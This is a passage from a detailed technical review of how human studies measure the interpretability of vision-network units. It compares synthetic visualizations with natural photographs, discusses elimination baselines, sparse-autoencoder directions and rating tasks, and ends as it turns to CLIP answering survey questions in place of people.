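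The researchers recruited 191 people in September 2023 and assigned each to one of four conditions. One group saw reference images made with the 2017 method, and another saw MACO images. A third saw MACO images with a mask that fades out the less important areas, and the fourth saw no references. No group saw natural photographs as references. Everyone answered 57 questions, covering 19 units in each of three networks, and the three groups with references saw four per unit.

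All 19 units were outputs for named classes, such as peacock, broccoli and cowboy boot, which brings the task closer to naming a concept. Someone who recognizes broccoli in a visualization only has to pick the version in which the broccoli is less covered. The units in the two earlier experiments came from inside the network and had no names, so a good result here doesn't show that MACO would help with those.

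The researchers analysed the odds of a right answer, meaning the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Compared with having no references, MACO images multiplied the odds by about 2.5 without the mask and by 2.0 with it, which wasn't a significant difference. Images from the 2017 method multiplied them by about 1.3, which wasn't significantly better than no references. MACO did significantly better than the 2017 method, with or without the mask.

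If people without references had been right 60% of the time, as in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, the three ratios would correspond to accuracies of roughly 79%, 75% and 66%. The last figure is almost the same as the 67% that Zimmermann and colleagues measured for the 2017 method. The two studies therefore agree quite well about how much that method helps, though only one found a statistically significant benefit.

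Fel and colleagues excluded 17 people for scoring significantly below chance, which could have affected the comparison. If all 191 had guessed, only about six would have scored that low, so some of the 17 must have been consistently wrong. They may have misread the question and chosen the version the machine responds to less. But an image that suggests the wrong feature would also make people consistently wrong, and excluding those people would make the image look better than it is. Excluding people for failing an attention check avoids this problem.

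Participants also found ViT, a vision transformer and the newest of the three designs, significantly harder to predict than the other two networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compares more networks using the choice between two different photographs, and concludes that larger networks are no easier to understand.

### Do natural images explain better, or just look more alike?

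The natural photographs had a clear advantage whenever the two query images were different photographs, but no advantage when they were copies of the same photograph, each covered in a different place.

| Experiment | Query images | No references | Synthetic references | Natural references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | Two photographs | Close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
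| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak references | Two photographs | Not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one strong reference | Two photographs | Not tested | 64% | 73% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, online repeat | Two photographs | Not tested | 65% | 84% |
| Main experiment in the same paper | One photograph, covered in two places | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

One possible reason for the lead is that natural references resemble the right answer in ways unrelated to the unit. The stronger query image comes from the same ranked list of photographs as the references, a little further up or down. If a unit responds to beaks, most of those photographs will contain birds, and many will also contain branches and leaves. A participant can match one leafy scene to another without noticing the beaks. Synthetic images rarely contain a whole scene, so they offer fewer of these accidental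 matches.

Covering one photograph in two places removes most of this help, because both versions show the same scene. The natural images' lead disappeared in this task, which suggests that resemblance explained it. However, the task's low ceiling could have hidden a real difference. The margins of error were 3 to 5 points on each score, so a lead of up to about five points for natural images could also have gone unnoticed.

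Zimmermann and colleagues provide some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that people were just matching one goose to another. They found that the natural references rarely had the same ImageNet label as the query image. But ImageNet has separate labels for a Kerry Blue Terrier and a Giant Schnauzer, so two photographs can look very similar and still have different labels.

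Synthetic images may have a disadvantage besides resemblance, since they may exaggerate a feature so much that people can't recognize the ordinary version of it in a photograph. Borowski and colleagues found that their synthetic images almost always drove the units about ten times as strongly as the natural photographs did. When they stopped the optimization early, once an image drove the unit as strongly as a natural photograph, the images hardly showed anything meaningful.

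Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection that natural references have an unfair advantage. They reply that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural images, so a fair test has to use them. They add that synthetic images need not look like photographs, which their supporters often consider a strength because it is supposed to let the images show more precisely what a unit responds to.

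This is a good reply if the goal is to predict how a unit will respond to similar photographs, and there's no reason to discount leafy scenes if they help with that. It is less convincing as a claim about explanation. Someone who has learned to match leafy scenes will predict the beak unit's responses well until they see a pigeon on a pavement, and an engineer looking for a fault is usually interested in such exceptions.

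The results for single units suggest that natural and synthetic images differ in what information they carry, not just in how much. For one unit in the last block of the network, only four of the ten participants were right with natural references, but nine were right with synthetic ones. For another unit it was the other way round. But ten answers per unit is very few, and the most lopsided of 45 cases will always look striking. If the two kinds of image complement each other, people should do best when they see both. Zimmermann and colleagues tried a mixture and saw no improvement, though again in a task where nothing improved the score much.

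A better test would pair each kind of reference with several kinds of query image, including drawings and photographs that show the feature in an unusual setting. If natural references still did better when the query images were drawings, resemblance between photographs couldn't be the reason. Resemblance would probably be the reason if natural references did better only with typical photographs.

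### Comparisons since 2023

The lead of natural images over visualizations was measured in 2020 with one visualization method and one fairly old network. MACO outperformed that method in 2023, but Fel and colleagues did not compare MACO with natural photographs, so nobody knows whether it would have closed the gap.

No direct comparison of synthetic and natural references seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reprints the MACO experiment with the same 191 participants. In a small user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants studied five natural photographs for each of two units, with the unit's response marked on every patch, and then predicted the responses in new photographs. The study started with 21 participants, and the task took an average of 25 minutes even with only two units.

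Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, ran a much larger study, but they showed each participant a MACO image, nine natural photographs and maps of where the unit responds together, so we can't tell from their scores how much each of the three contributed. They also dropped the task of choosing between two query images, because people can choose correctly by working out which image the unit does not respond to.

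## Right answers reached by elimination

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, by Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel, uses the choice between two photographs to compare whole networks. It tests whether larger and newer image classifiers are easier to interpret. They might be, because in a network with more units, fewer units should have to respond to several unrelated things. The nine networks range in size from GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's one million.

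They drew about 80 units at random from each network. They used the task from Borowski and colleagues, which showed nine strongly activating references on the right of the screen and nine weakly activating ones on the left.

With natural photographs as references, people scored roughly 80% for all nine networks, and most differences between networks were too small to be statistically significant. People scored slightly lower on ConvNeXt and ViT, a vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old at the time. Visualizations scored lower than photographs for all seven networks that had them, so the photographs' advantage over the 2017 method is not limited to Inception V1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel left visualizations out for the two vision transformers because they knew of no sound way to make them.

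They also tried the less extreme query images that Borowski and colleagues had planned to test. For two networks, they took query images from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's responses instead of the very top, and made matching changes at the other end. Scores fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, although the references were as extreme as before. With visualizations as references, people scored close to chance on the harder query images.

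### Knowing what a unit does not respond to

Participants can also find the answer from the weakly activating references, since these too can share a recognizable look. Suppose the nine weakly activating images on the left all show corn, and so does one of the query images. A participant can choose the other query image without understanding anything about the images on the right. Colin and colleagues give an example in which it is easy to see that the unit does not detect corn but hard to say what it does detect.

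To measure how much elimination helps, Colin and colleagues rebuilt the questions for two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They ranked 50,000 photographs by each unit's response, then replaced the strongly activating references with images ranked around 25,000 and kept the weakly activating ones. If people needed the strong references to choose correctly, their scores should have fallen to 50%.

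| Network | Participants | Answers | Correct with mid-ranked images | 95% interval | Correct in the 2023 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1–62.0% | 83% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3–55.9% | 80% |

This is the kind of uninformative-image baseline that the trojan survey lacked. The intervals treat every answer as independent, but each person answered 40 questions and many people saw the same units, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. That could matter for the 53.6%, which is not far above chance. The 60% would still be above chance, and the difference between the two networks would very probably remain.

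### Does the ranking reverse?

In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored three points higher than ViT-B/32. When Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline, the order reverses. The ViT is 27 points above its baseline (26.4 with the unrounded baseline of 53.6%), and ResNet-50 is 23 points above its own. They conclude that raw accuracy can't be used to compare networks.

The reversal depends on the subtraction. ResNet-50, with a baseline of 60%, can gain at most 40 points, while the ViT, with a baseline of 53.6%, can gain 46.4. If people answered every question correctly for both networks, subtraction would still put the ViT ahead. The correction for guessing, with the measured baseline in place of the chance level, avoids this problem because it divides each network's gain by the largest gain possible. ResNet-50 then scores 0.23/0.40 and the ViT scores 0.264/0.464, which are both about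 57%, so the networks are tied on this scale.

The two corrections make different assumptions about the questions that people can solve by elimination. For ResNet-50, a score of 83% on two options means people found the answer in 66% of questions and guessed in the other 34%. A baseline of 60% means people can answer 20% of the questions by elimination alone. If people never understand the strong references in those questions, understanding accounts for 66 − 20 = 46% of questions. If they always understand them, elimination adds nothing, and understanding accounts for the full 66%. Division assumes that understanding and elimination are independent. The same arithmetic gives a narrower range for the ViT, because elimination works in only 7% of its questions.

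| Assumption about questions solvable by elimination | ResNet-50 understood | ViT-B/32 understood | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People never understand the strong references too (subtraction) | 46% | 53% | ViT |
| They understand them as often as in other questions (division) | about 57% | about 57% | Neither |
| They always understand them too (no correction) | 66% | 60% | ResNet-50 |

Averages can't show which row is right, but comparing each unit's score in the control with its score in the original task would help. A unit with very coherent images at one end of its range may well have coherent images at the other, which would favour the last row. The corn example, however, belongs in the first row.

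Chance could also account for the reversal. Colin and colleagues read the 83% off a graph and gave it a margin of 2 points. If the ViT's 80% has a similar margin, the difference between the two subtracted scores is 3.4 points, give or take about 4. The 83% may also not be very stable. When Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues repeated the task with largely the same ResNet-50 units in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), people scored 78.8%. With that figure, division gives ResNet-50 only 47%.

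None of this shows that the original order was right. Before their main study, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had decided that a difference of at least 10 points between networks would matter in practice, and they drew no conclusion from a three-point gap. But the control does show that the baseline can differ by about six points between two networks, so a gap of that size in raw accuracy may not reflect how well people understand the units.

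### Are mid-ranked images uninformative?

Colin and colleagues say that the mid-ranked images carry "little to no information about the feature's visual content", but they don't test this separately. These images lack whatever activates the unit most, yet they still activate it more than the nine images on the left do. Whether this difference helps participants depends on the unit. If the unit responds to beaks, the mid-ranked images are probably a random assortment, and participants can only answer by elimination. If it responds to brightness, the left-hand images will be dark, the mid-ranked ones moderately lit and the right answer very bright, so participants can see from the references which way the response increases. They have then partly understood the unit, and a correction that treats their right answers as baseline removes that understanding along with the effect of elimination.

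Replacing both sets of references with mid-ranked images would help to separate these cases. People should then score 50%, unless they can tell the answer from the query images alone. In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, people without references scored close to 50%, but with a different network. Replacing only the weak references would directly measure how well people do when they can't use those references to eliminate an option.

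One argument for allowing elimination is that someone who has learned that corn suppresses a unit has learned something true about it and can use this to predict its response. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel argue that their task closely mirrors how researchers study units in practice. But networks such as ResNet-50 often set negative values to zero in the next step, so a picture of corn has the same effect as any other picture that leaves the unit inactive. Lists of things that a network doesn't call a cicada are also of little help to an engineer who wants to know what makes it use that label.

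### Single neurons and learned directions

Comparing networks in this way has another problem besides elimination. The 2023 study tested single channels, on the assumption that each one stands for something. *Network Dissection* (2017) provided evidence for this. Bau, Zhou and colleagues rotated the 256 channels of one layer of AlexNet, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The further they rotated, the fewer units matched concepts that people had labelled. The network's own units therefore match these concepts better than random mixtures do, but some other set of mixtures might match them better still.

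The main reason to expect this is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Each neuron then belongs to several combinations. If one neuron belongs to the combinations for cat faces and for car bonnets, its most activating photographs will include both, and a participant who looks for what they share will find nothing. The network may still represent cat faces well, but in a combination of neurons that the participant hasn't been shown.

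A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover the combinations. It takes the activations a that the main network produces for a piece of an image and learns to rewrite them as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The directions d are the same for all images, but the strengths z vary by image. During training, the autoencoder adjusts the directions to make the sum as close to a as possible, but it may use only a few of them at a time. In the 2026 study, Colin and colleagues allow 38 non-zero strengths from a list of 3,840 or 7,680 directions, ten times the number of neurons in the layer. Because so few directions are active at once, each should stand for one recognizable thing. Researchers can then treat a direction as a unit, with z as its response.

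In their 2024 study, Colin and colleagues compared single neurons with learned directions in two older networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. They learned the directions with non-negative matrix factorization, a related method that writes activations as the same kind of sum but forbids negative values. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most, learned ten directions from the activations in that layer, and chose the direction that was most often the strongest. They checked that these directions affect the network's output at least as much as the neurons do. Then 481 people took part in three experiments with the two-image task.

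In two of the experiments they also tried to prevent elimination, which they illustrate with a unit that is evidently "not about a monkey". For each question, they searched the 400 weakest images for nine from the same ImageNet categories as the strong references, and widened the categories step by step if there weren't enough. If both sets show dogs, for example, participants can't use "not a dog" to rule out an answer.

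| Experiment | Categories matched | Single neurons | Learned directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

People did better with the learned directions every time. The weak images for learned directions might have been easier to rule out, which could explain the advantage, since nobody measured a mid-ranked baseline for either kind of unit. But the advantage grew when the researchers made elimination harder, and it should have shrunk if elimination explained it. Matching the categories may even have helped, because comparing two sets of dog images makes it easier to see what only one set has. Colin and colleagues looked through the questions by hand and judged that the matching had only partly worked.

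The choice of units also changed the comparison between networks. ResNet-50 and VGG16 were nearly equal when single neurons were used, but ResNet-50 led by 3.6 points with learned directions. Colin and colleagues attribute this to superposition, since ResNet-50's directions are spread over more neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* similarly reports that single neurons in AlexNet were less interpretable than the directions along which the activations vary most.

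### Clicking and describing

In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues replaced the two-image task with two tasks that offer no wrong answer to eliminate. Participants saw the same explanation in both tasks, with a heatmap for each of the nine photographs. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that repeatedly hides random parts of a picture to find which parts the response depends on.

In the first task, participants saw a new photograph and clicked on the place where they thought the feature was. A RISE heatmap of that photograph provided the answer. The simplest score would be the share of the picture with a lower heatmap value than the clicked point, p. But heatmaps differ in shape, with some features confined to a small spot and others spread over half the picture. The researchers therefore also worked out p_μ, the share of the picture below the heatmap's average value, and set the score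 to 0.5 there:

s = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

If a feature occupies a small spot, 80% of the picture may be below the average (p_μ = 80%). A click on a point with a higher value than 90% of the picture (p = 90%) then scores 0.75. A click with the same p scores 0.9 if the feature is spread out and p_μ is 50%.

If random clicks are equally likely to land on any point, their average score is 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, which is 0.5 for the spread-out feature but 0.35 for the small spot. Networks with compact features therefore have a lower true chance level. Because the study treats 0.5 as chance level, their scores look slightly worse than they should. In the first version of the paper, Colin and colleagues incorrectly stated that random clicks average 0.5 for every feature, but the current version has dropped the statement.

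A participant who has no idea what the feature is will probably click on the main object rather than at random. This may work quite often, because the researchers selected features that matter for classifying a picture. Through similar reasoning, people who had to choose between two covered versions of a photograph reached 60% without references. The instructions warned participants that the feature is not necessarily about the main object, but the task still needs its own baseline, and the study reports none. Showing people the explanation of a different feature would provide one.

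In the second task, participants described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Other studies have also asked for free descriptions, but marking them by hand is laborious, so Colin and colleagues calculated two scores instead. For plausibility, they cut a small square around the heatmap's peak in each of the nine photographs and used CLIP to measure how similar the description was to the squares. These similarities ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, while descriptions paired with another feature's images averaged 0.19. For agreement, they used a language model that turns sentences into vectors, and measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

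### Six networks compared

About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers roughly 13,400 clicks and descriptions from the 377 who passed the quality checks. All six networks are vision transformers, and all but the smaller ViT-S are about the same size. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which developers train for general use and then adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. The table gives medians for the first three scores and averages for confidence.

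| Network | Click score (×100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beats every foundation model of its size on all three measures. The baseline for plausibility is 0.19, and SigLIP scores 0.063 above it, about three quarters of ViT-B's margin of 0.083, although their raw scores look almost identical. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) also reports that supervised networks lead in the click task.

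People's confidence predicted their accuracy poorly. They felt surest about DINOv2, the network with the lowest click score and the lowest agreement. The rank correlation between confidence and plausibility was 0.34, and between confidence and agreement 0.30, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. Similarly, in the 2023 study, confident answers were more often right for almost all networks when people saw natural references, but for at most two networks when they saw visualizations. A survey that asks people how clear they find a visualization may therefore give high scores to images that mislead them.

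Colin and colleagues found no significant link between these scores and how well a network classifies or segments images. But six networks are too few to rule one out, since even a correlation of −0.77 between segmentation and plausibility was not significant. The best predictor they found was the compactness of a network's features, which correlated at 0.91 with the click score and 0.99 with plausibility. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel looked for a similar effect within networks and found no reliable relation between a unit's score and how concentrated its activations were. The studies differ in the units, the task and the level of comparison, so both results could be right. But Colin and colleagues' 2026 study measures compactness from the same kind of heatmap used to decide whether a click is correct, so compactness and the click score are not fully independent.

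### Heatmaps and CLIP similarity as answer keys

In the two-image task, the right answer came from the network, but in the new tasks it comes from other software, RISE. RISE only estimates where a feature is, and another method may give a different map. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a second method, HSIC, every network's score fell by 6 to 14 points. They report that the broad order survives, which is true of the top and bottom of the list. But ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both CLIP and DINOv3. The second set of maps therefore gives considerably weaker support for the claim that foundation models are harder to interpret.

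CLIP similarity has a different weakness. It measures how well a description suits the pictures, even if the description doesn't name what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to beaks and all nine squares also include feathers, "feathers" will score well. The researchers used small squares instead of whole photographs to credit descriptions more specific than the main object, such as "stingray's bulging eyes" instead of "stingray". They concede that CLIP similarity is only a proxy, and say there is currently no reliable way to test a free description against these networks directly.

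CLIP is also one of the six networks tested, and its features got the best plausibility score of the four foundation models. When Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other models, a supervised network always came first and SigLIP always came last, even when SigLIP was the scorer. A general bias toward a scorer's own features is therefore unlikely. CLIP's rank was less stable, and it fell behind both DINO networks when BLIP was the scorer.

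Both tasks also depend on the sparse autoencoders. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder for each network from a different random start, only about half of the directions for CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match in the second autoencoder, compared with 80% for ViT-B. Leaving out the unmatched directions changed each network's click score by at most 3.3 points, so the results don't seem to depend much on unstable directions.

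How much each autoencoder leaves out may matter more. The autoencoders for ViT-S and ViT-B reproduce about 72% of the variation in the activations, and the one for SigLIP reproduces 90%. Colin and colleagues dismiss this as an explanation because better reproduction doesn't go with better scores, but it does go with worse ones. Ranking the six networks from the least complete autoencoder to the most complete gives their order on plausibility from best to worst, except that DINOv2 and DINOv3, which differ by 0.001, are swapped. An autoencoder that captures less may be capturing only the simpler features, in which case the supervised networks would look easier to interpret partly because participants never saw their harder features. With six networks, the pattern could be a coincidence. Retraining the autoencoders until they all reproduce the same share of the variation would test this explanation.

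## Ratings and free naming instead of fixed options

Colin and colleagues' click and description tasks had no wrong options to eliminate. Görgün and colleagues had already tried other ways of doing without them in 2025, when they tested VITAL, their method of matching an image's activations to those of real photographs. Fifty-eight volunteers filled in an online form with three parts:

- For ten random ImageNet classes, they read the class name and rated visualizations of it from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).
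- For ten neurons inside the network, they saw the pieces of photographs that activate the neuron most and rated how well visualizations of the neuron reflect them.
- They described nine visualizations in a word or a short phrase, with no name or photograph to go by.

The survey compared VITAL with MACO and DeepInversion, which raises the output for a class while keeping the network's activations close to their usual averages. DeepInversion can't visualize inner neurons, so the second part compared VITAL with MACO only. In both rating tasks, VITAL's images received roughly ten times as many high ratings (4 or 5) as the other methods' did.

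### Ratings with the answer given

Ratings don't require researchers to choose alternatives, so an image can't get a high rating just because the alternatives were implausible. But participants are given the name, so they know what they are supposed to see, just as the label "goose" can make feathery texture look like a goose. Görgün and colleagues concede that this part has the "largest implicit bias". To measure this effect, researchers could show some of the images under a wrong name. If an image of espresso were rated nearly as highly under "candle", its rating under "espresso" would be very weak evidence that it looks like espresso.

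Ratings also have no chance level, and a ten-to-one ratio between two methods' shares of high ratings depends on how strict participants are. Suppose impressions of clarity follow a bell curve with the same spread for both methods, and 5% of one method's ratings and 50% of the other's are 4 or higher. The average impressions then differ by 1.64 standard deviations. If participants lowered their standard for a 4 by one standard deviation, the shares would rise to 26% and 84%, and the ratio would drop from ten to about three, even though the images were the same.

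The second part favours VITAL for another reason. For an inner neuron, VITAL imitates the patches of photographs that activate the neuron most, and participants judged the visualizations against such patches. MACO doesn't use them, so only VITAL was designed for something close to this test. The high ratings confirm that VITAL does what its developers intended, but they are weaker evidence that its images explain the neuron better. A more accurate image could even get a lower rating. If all the patches show grass that the neuron ignores, an image that correctly leaves out the grass will look less like them.

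### Free naming and how to mark it

Free naming removes both the distractors and the hint. The naming task came in three versions, each using a different method's image for a given target word. For "espresso", one version had VITAL's image, another had DeepInversion's and the third had MACO's. This kept participants from recognizing espresso in a poor image only because they had just seen it in a good one. Participants picked a version themselves, which is less safe than random assignment, though they had no obvious reason to prefer one.

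Görgün and colleagues scored each answer by its similarity to the class name, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns text into vectors. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'. At the lowest 5% of answers, its similarity was close to 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others. If the three versions divided the images evenly among the methods, each method received 174 answers, so the lowest 5% is about nine answers.

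A similarity of 0.5 is hard to interpret because Görgün and colleagues give no baseline for unrelated words. They could have calculated one by comparing each answer with the class names from the other eight questions. If unrelated words typically score 0.25, the worst answers for MACO and DeepInversion were wrong. Without a baseline, the comparison between methods is more reliable than the individual scores.

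With automatic marking, researchers don't have to decide case by case which answers to accept, as the competition organizers had to with "flowerpot" and "Christmas tree". It also gives partial credit, so "coffee" should do well as an answer for "espresso". But it compares the answer's meaning with the label's, so it can give a low score to an accurate description of what someone saw. "Tea" would probably score higher than "brown circle with foam", even though the second answer may describe the picture perfectly.

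Görgün and colleagues used free naming only for class outputs. Inner neurons have no agreed names, so they used photographs for those instead. This makes free naming, the format with the fewest hints, hardest to use on the units that researchers know least about.

A recognizable image of espresso may also reflect the photographs behind it more than the class output. For a class, VITAL normally imitates 50 photographs of that class, and the class output isn't part of the objective. The network labels nearly all the resulting images correctly, so they contain enough for it to recognize the class, but they may also contain much that isn't needed for this. When Görgün and colleagues weighted the activations by their relevance to the class output, the image for "agaric", a mushroom, showed only the cap and the colour of the spores. They describe this as a trade-off between helping people understand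 the image and staying faithful to the network's reasoning. The version with the whole mushroom would probably score higher on a naming test.

### The same methods with two options, and with CLIP

Görgün and colleagues ran a second study with 42 people, using the two-option task used by Zimmermann and colleagues and in the MACO study. It covered four class outputs and nine inner neurons of ResNet-50, and participants rated their confidence from 1 to 3.

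The researchers also had CLIP label the class visualizations, as a test without people. They described each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in 80 ways, such as "a photo of a" followed by the label, and averaged CLIP's vectors for these phrases. CLIP's answer was the class whose average vector was most similar to the image's vector. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, with people's average confidence in brackets.

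| Images | CLIP's first label correct | Correct label in CLIP's top five | People correct, class outputs | People correct, inner neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69% | 92% | Not tested | Not tested |
| VITAL | 67% | 93% | 100% (2.81) | 95% (2.43) |
| DeepInversion | 30% | 55% | 100% (2.62) | Not available |
| MACO | 13% | 30% | 93% (2.51) | 89% (2.14) |
| Fourier | 7% | 18% | 90% (2.45) | 87% (2.05) |

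CLIP scores and people's confidence rank the methods in the same order, but the gaps between methods differ greatly. VITAL's large lead over MACO in the ratings shrinks to six or seven percentage points when people choose between two options, partly because scores near 90% leave little room for improvement. The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for class outputs and 126 for inner neurons. If so, VITAL leads MACO by three answers for class outputs, a difference chance would produce about one time in four, and by eight answers for inner neurons, which is also not statistically significant.

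The second study had no comparison group that saw no references. In the MACO researchers' pilot, people without references were right 83% of the time, so even the 87% for Fourier images may have little to do with the images.

CLIP's results show a much clearer difference between the methods, and VITAL also scored highest on the four other networks tested. But CLIP labels VITAL's images about as accurately as real photographs, and for one vision transformer more accurately (68% against 65%). This may be because VITAL combines features from 50 photographs, which makes its images more typical of the class than many single photographs are. These results don't show that people find the images as clear as photographs, which Görgün and colleagues could have checked by including photographs in the naming task.

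The researchers found MACO's images more readable at 1,024 pixels a side than at 224, but CLIP's accuracy fell from 13% to 1.6% at the larger size. This version of CLIP works with pictures of 224 pixels a side, so it can't use the extra detail. The researchers treat their own impression as subjective, which seems too quick, since the images are meant for people. Asking participants to name what they saw at each size would have shown whether the larger images were clearer.

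### "Yes", "Maybe" or "No"

A still simpler question is whether a unit looks interpretable at all. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), raters answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No", scored as 1, 0.5 and 0. They judged single neurons and directions learned by sparse autoencoders, without knowing which was which. The researchers first rated a sample of 640 examples per layer themselves. To check for their own bias, they paid 16 students without expertise in the field to do the same task for about two hours each.

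Both groups rated the learned directions as more interpretable than single neurons in every layer. The raters didn't know which kind of unit they were seeing, so a preference for sparse autoencoders can't easily explain the result. They saw the photographs and patches that most activated each unit, along with related class labels. The researchers had considered synthetic visualizations but didn't use them because they expected them to be less interpretable, so the ratings don't measure how well such images work.

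These ratings record an impression and have no right answer. A rater who thinks a unit responds to birds, when it actually responds to the branches they sit on, will answer "Yes", and that answer counts as much as one based on a correct interpretation. Raters also gave a brief explanation, but the score doesn't depend on whether the explanation is correct. Asking raters to use their explanations to predict the unit's response to new photographs would expose such mistakes.

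Low ratings are ambiguous too. Both groups gave their lowest ratings to units in the middle layers, where the researchers found directions for things like vanishing points and the narrow space between two objects. People may recognize such a pattern in a new picture even if they can't easily describe it. Averaging also hides disagreement between raters. A unit that everyone rates "Maybe" gets the same 0.5 as one that half the raters find clear and half find meaningless.

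### Four pathologists

Most people couldn't correctly label even real medical images. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, therefore asked four pathologists, one of them board-certified, to label real and synthetic images of tissue. The network recognized either nine types of tissue found in colorectal cancer slides or up to eleven cancers. The pathologists chose one label per image from a fixed list, or marked the image "???" if they were uncertain, so they didn't have to guess.

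Some of the images were class visualizations, which maximize the output for one label. Others came from activation atlases. To make an atlas, the researchers arranged the activations from many real patches on a map, divided the map into squares, and created an image to match the average activations in each square. These images have no single right answer, so the main measure was how often the pathologists agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa is

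κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

where A is the share of pairs of pathologists who gave the same label, averaged over the images, and E is the share expected by chance from how often each label was used. This has the same form as the correction for guessing. The table gives kappa for each set of images.

| Images | Labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans | Nine tissue types | 0.75 |
| Class visualizations | Nine tissue types | 0.31 |
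| Activation atlas | Nine tissue types | 0.58 |
| Atlas of five cancers | Colon and rectal cancer merged | 0.82 |
| The same atlas | All five separate | 0.59 |
| Atlas of eleven cancers | Adenocarcinomas merged | 0.37 |
| The same atlas | All eleven separate | 0.11 |

Two pathologists agreed on 78% of the real scans and 39% of the class visualizations, assuming that the pathologists used the nine tissue labels about equally often. In the class visualizations, the pathologists still recognized fat, lymphocytes, normal colon lining and tumour fairly consistently, but they often confused connective tissue with smooth muscle. Gustav and colleagues point out that these two also look alike in real tissue, where both stain pink and contain elongated cells.

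The real scans provide a human baseline, which the VITAL study lacked. Gustav and colleagues argue that the overlap in the atlases reflects real similarity between tissues, since it increased where pathologists also disagreed about real images. That is plausible for closely related cancers, but tissue similarity can't explain the drop from 0.75 to 0.31, because the nine labels were the same for both. Something must have been lost in the visualizations or in what the network had learned.

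The list of labels also affected agreement. Within one atlas, separating colon from rectal cancer lowered kappa from 0.82 to 0.59 with the same images. Very similar options can therefore reduce agreement among experts, much as hard distractors reduce scores among laypeople. Gustav and colleagues' abstract reports a larger contrast, 0.82 for broad groups of cancers and 0.11 for individual ones, but these figures come from different atlases.

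Experts can use details that most laypeople would overlook, such as the shape of a nucleus. But their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. All four might take dense dark dots for lymphocytes because they know what lymphocytes look like, even if the network responds only to the dots' colour. Gustav and colleagues therefore interpret agreement as consistency and don't claim that it validates the network.

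With only four experts, personal habits can also affect the results. When the adenocarcinomas were merged, only one pathologist used "???" on the atlases. Five of the paper's co-authors examined the samples and interpreted the visualizations, and two of them also helped design the study, so the four annotators were probably not outsiders. Repeating the task with pathologists from other hospitals would show whether the agreement depends on shared training or familiarity with the project.

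## Machines that answer in place of people

Surveys are expensive and cover only a small part of a network. The 2023 comparison of nine networks cost at least $12,000 and covered 767 units, or about $16 per unit. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, estimate that testing every unit of 835 networks this way would cost more than a billion dollars. A program that answers in place of people would make this affordable and could help researchers train networks that are easier to interpret. To support this work, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* came with a public dataset of more than 130,000 human answers.

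A machine that stands in for people has to reproduce their mistakes as well as their right answers. People were right less than half the time in the trojan survey, so a machine that answered every question correctly would be a poor substitute.

### CLIP takes the trojan survey

Casper and colleagues gave CLIP the same eight-option questions that they gave people. CLIP turned each visualization and each option into a vector, using its image encoder for pictures and its text encoder for words. The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity s between the visualization and each option, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They multiplied the similarities by a constant c and applied a softmax, which turns them into confidences that add up to 100%:

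confidence in option i = exp(c·s_i) / [exp(c·s_1) + … + exp(c·s_8)]

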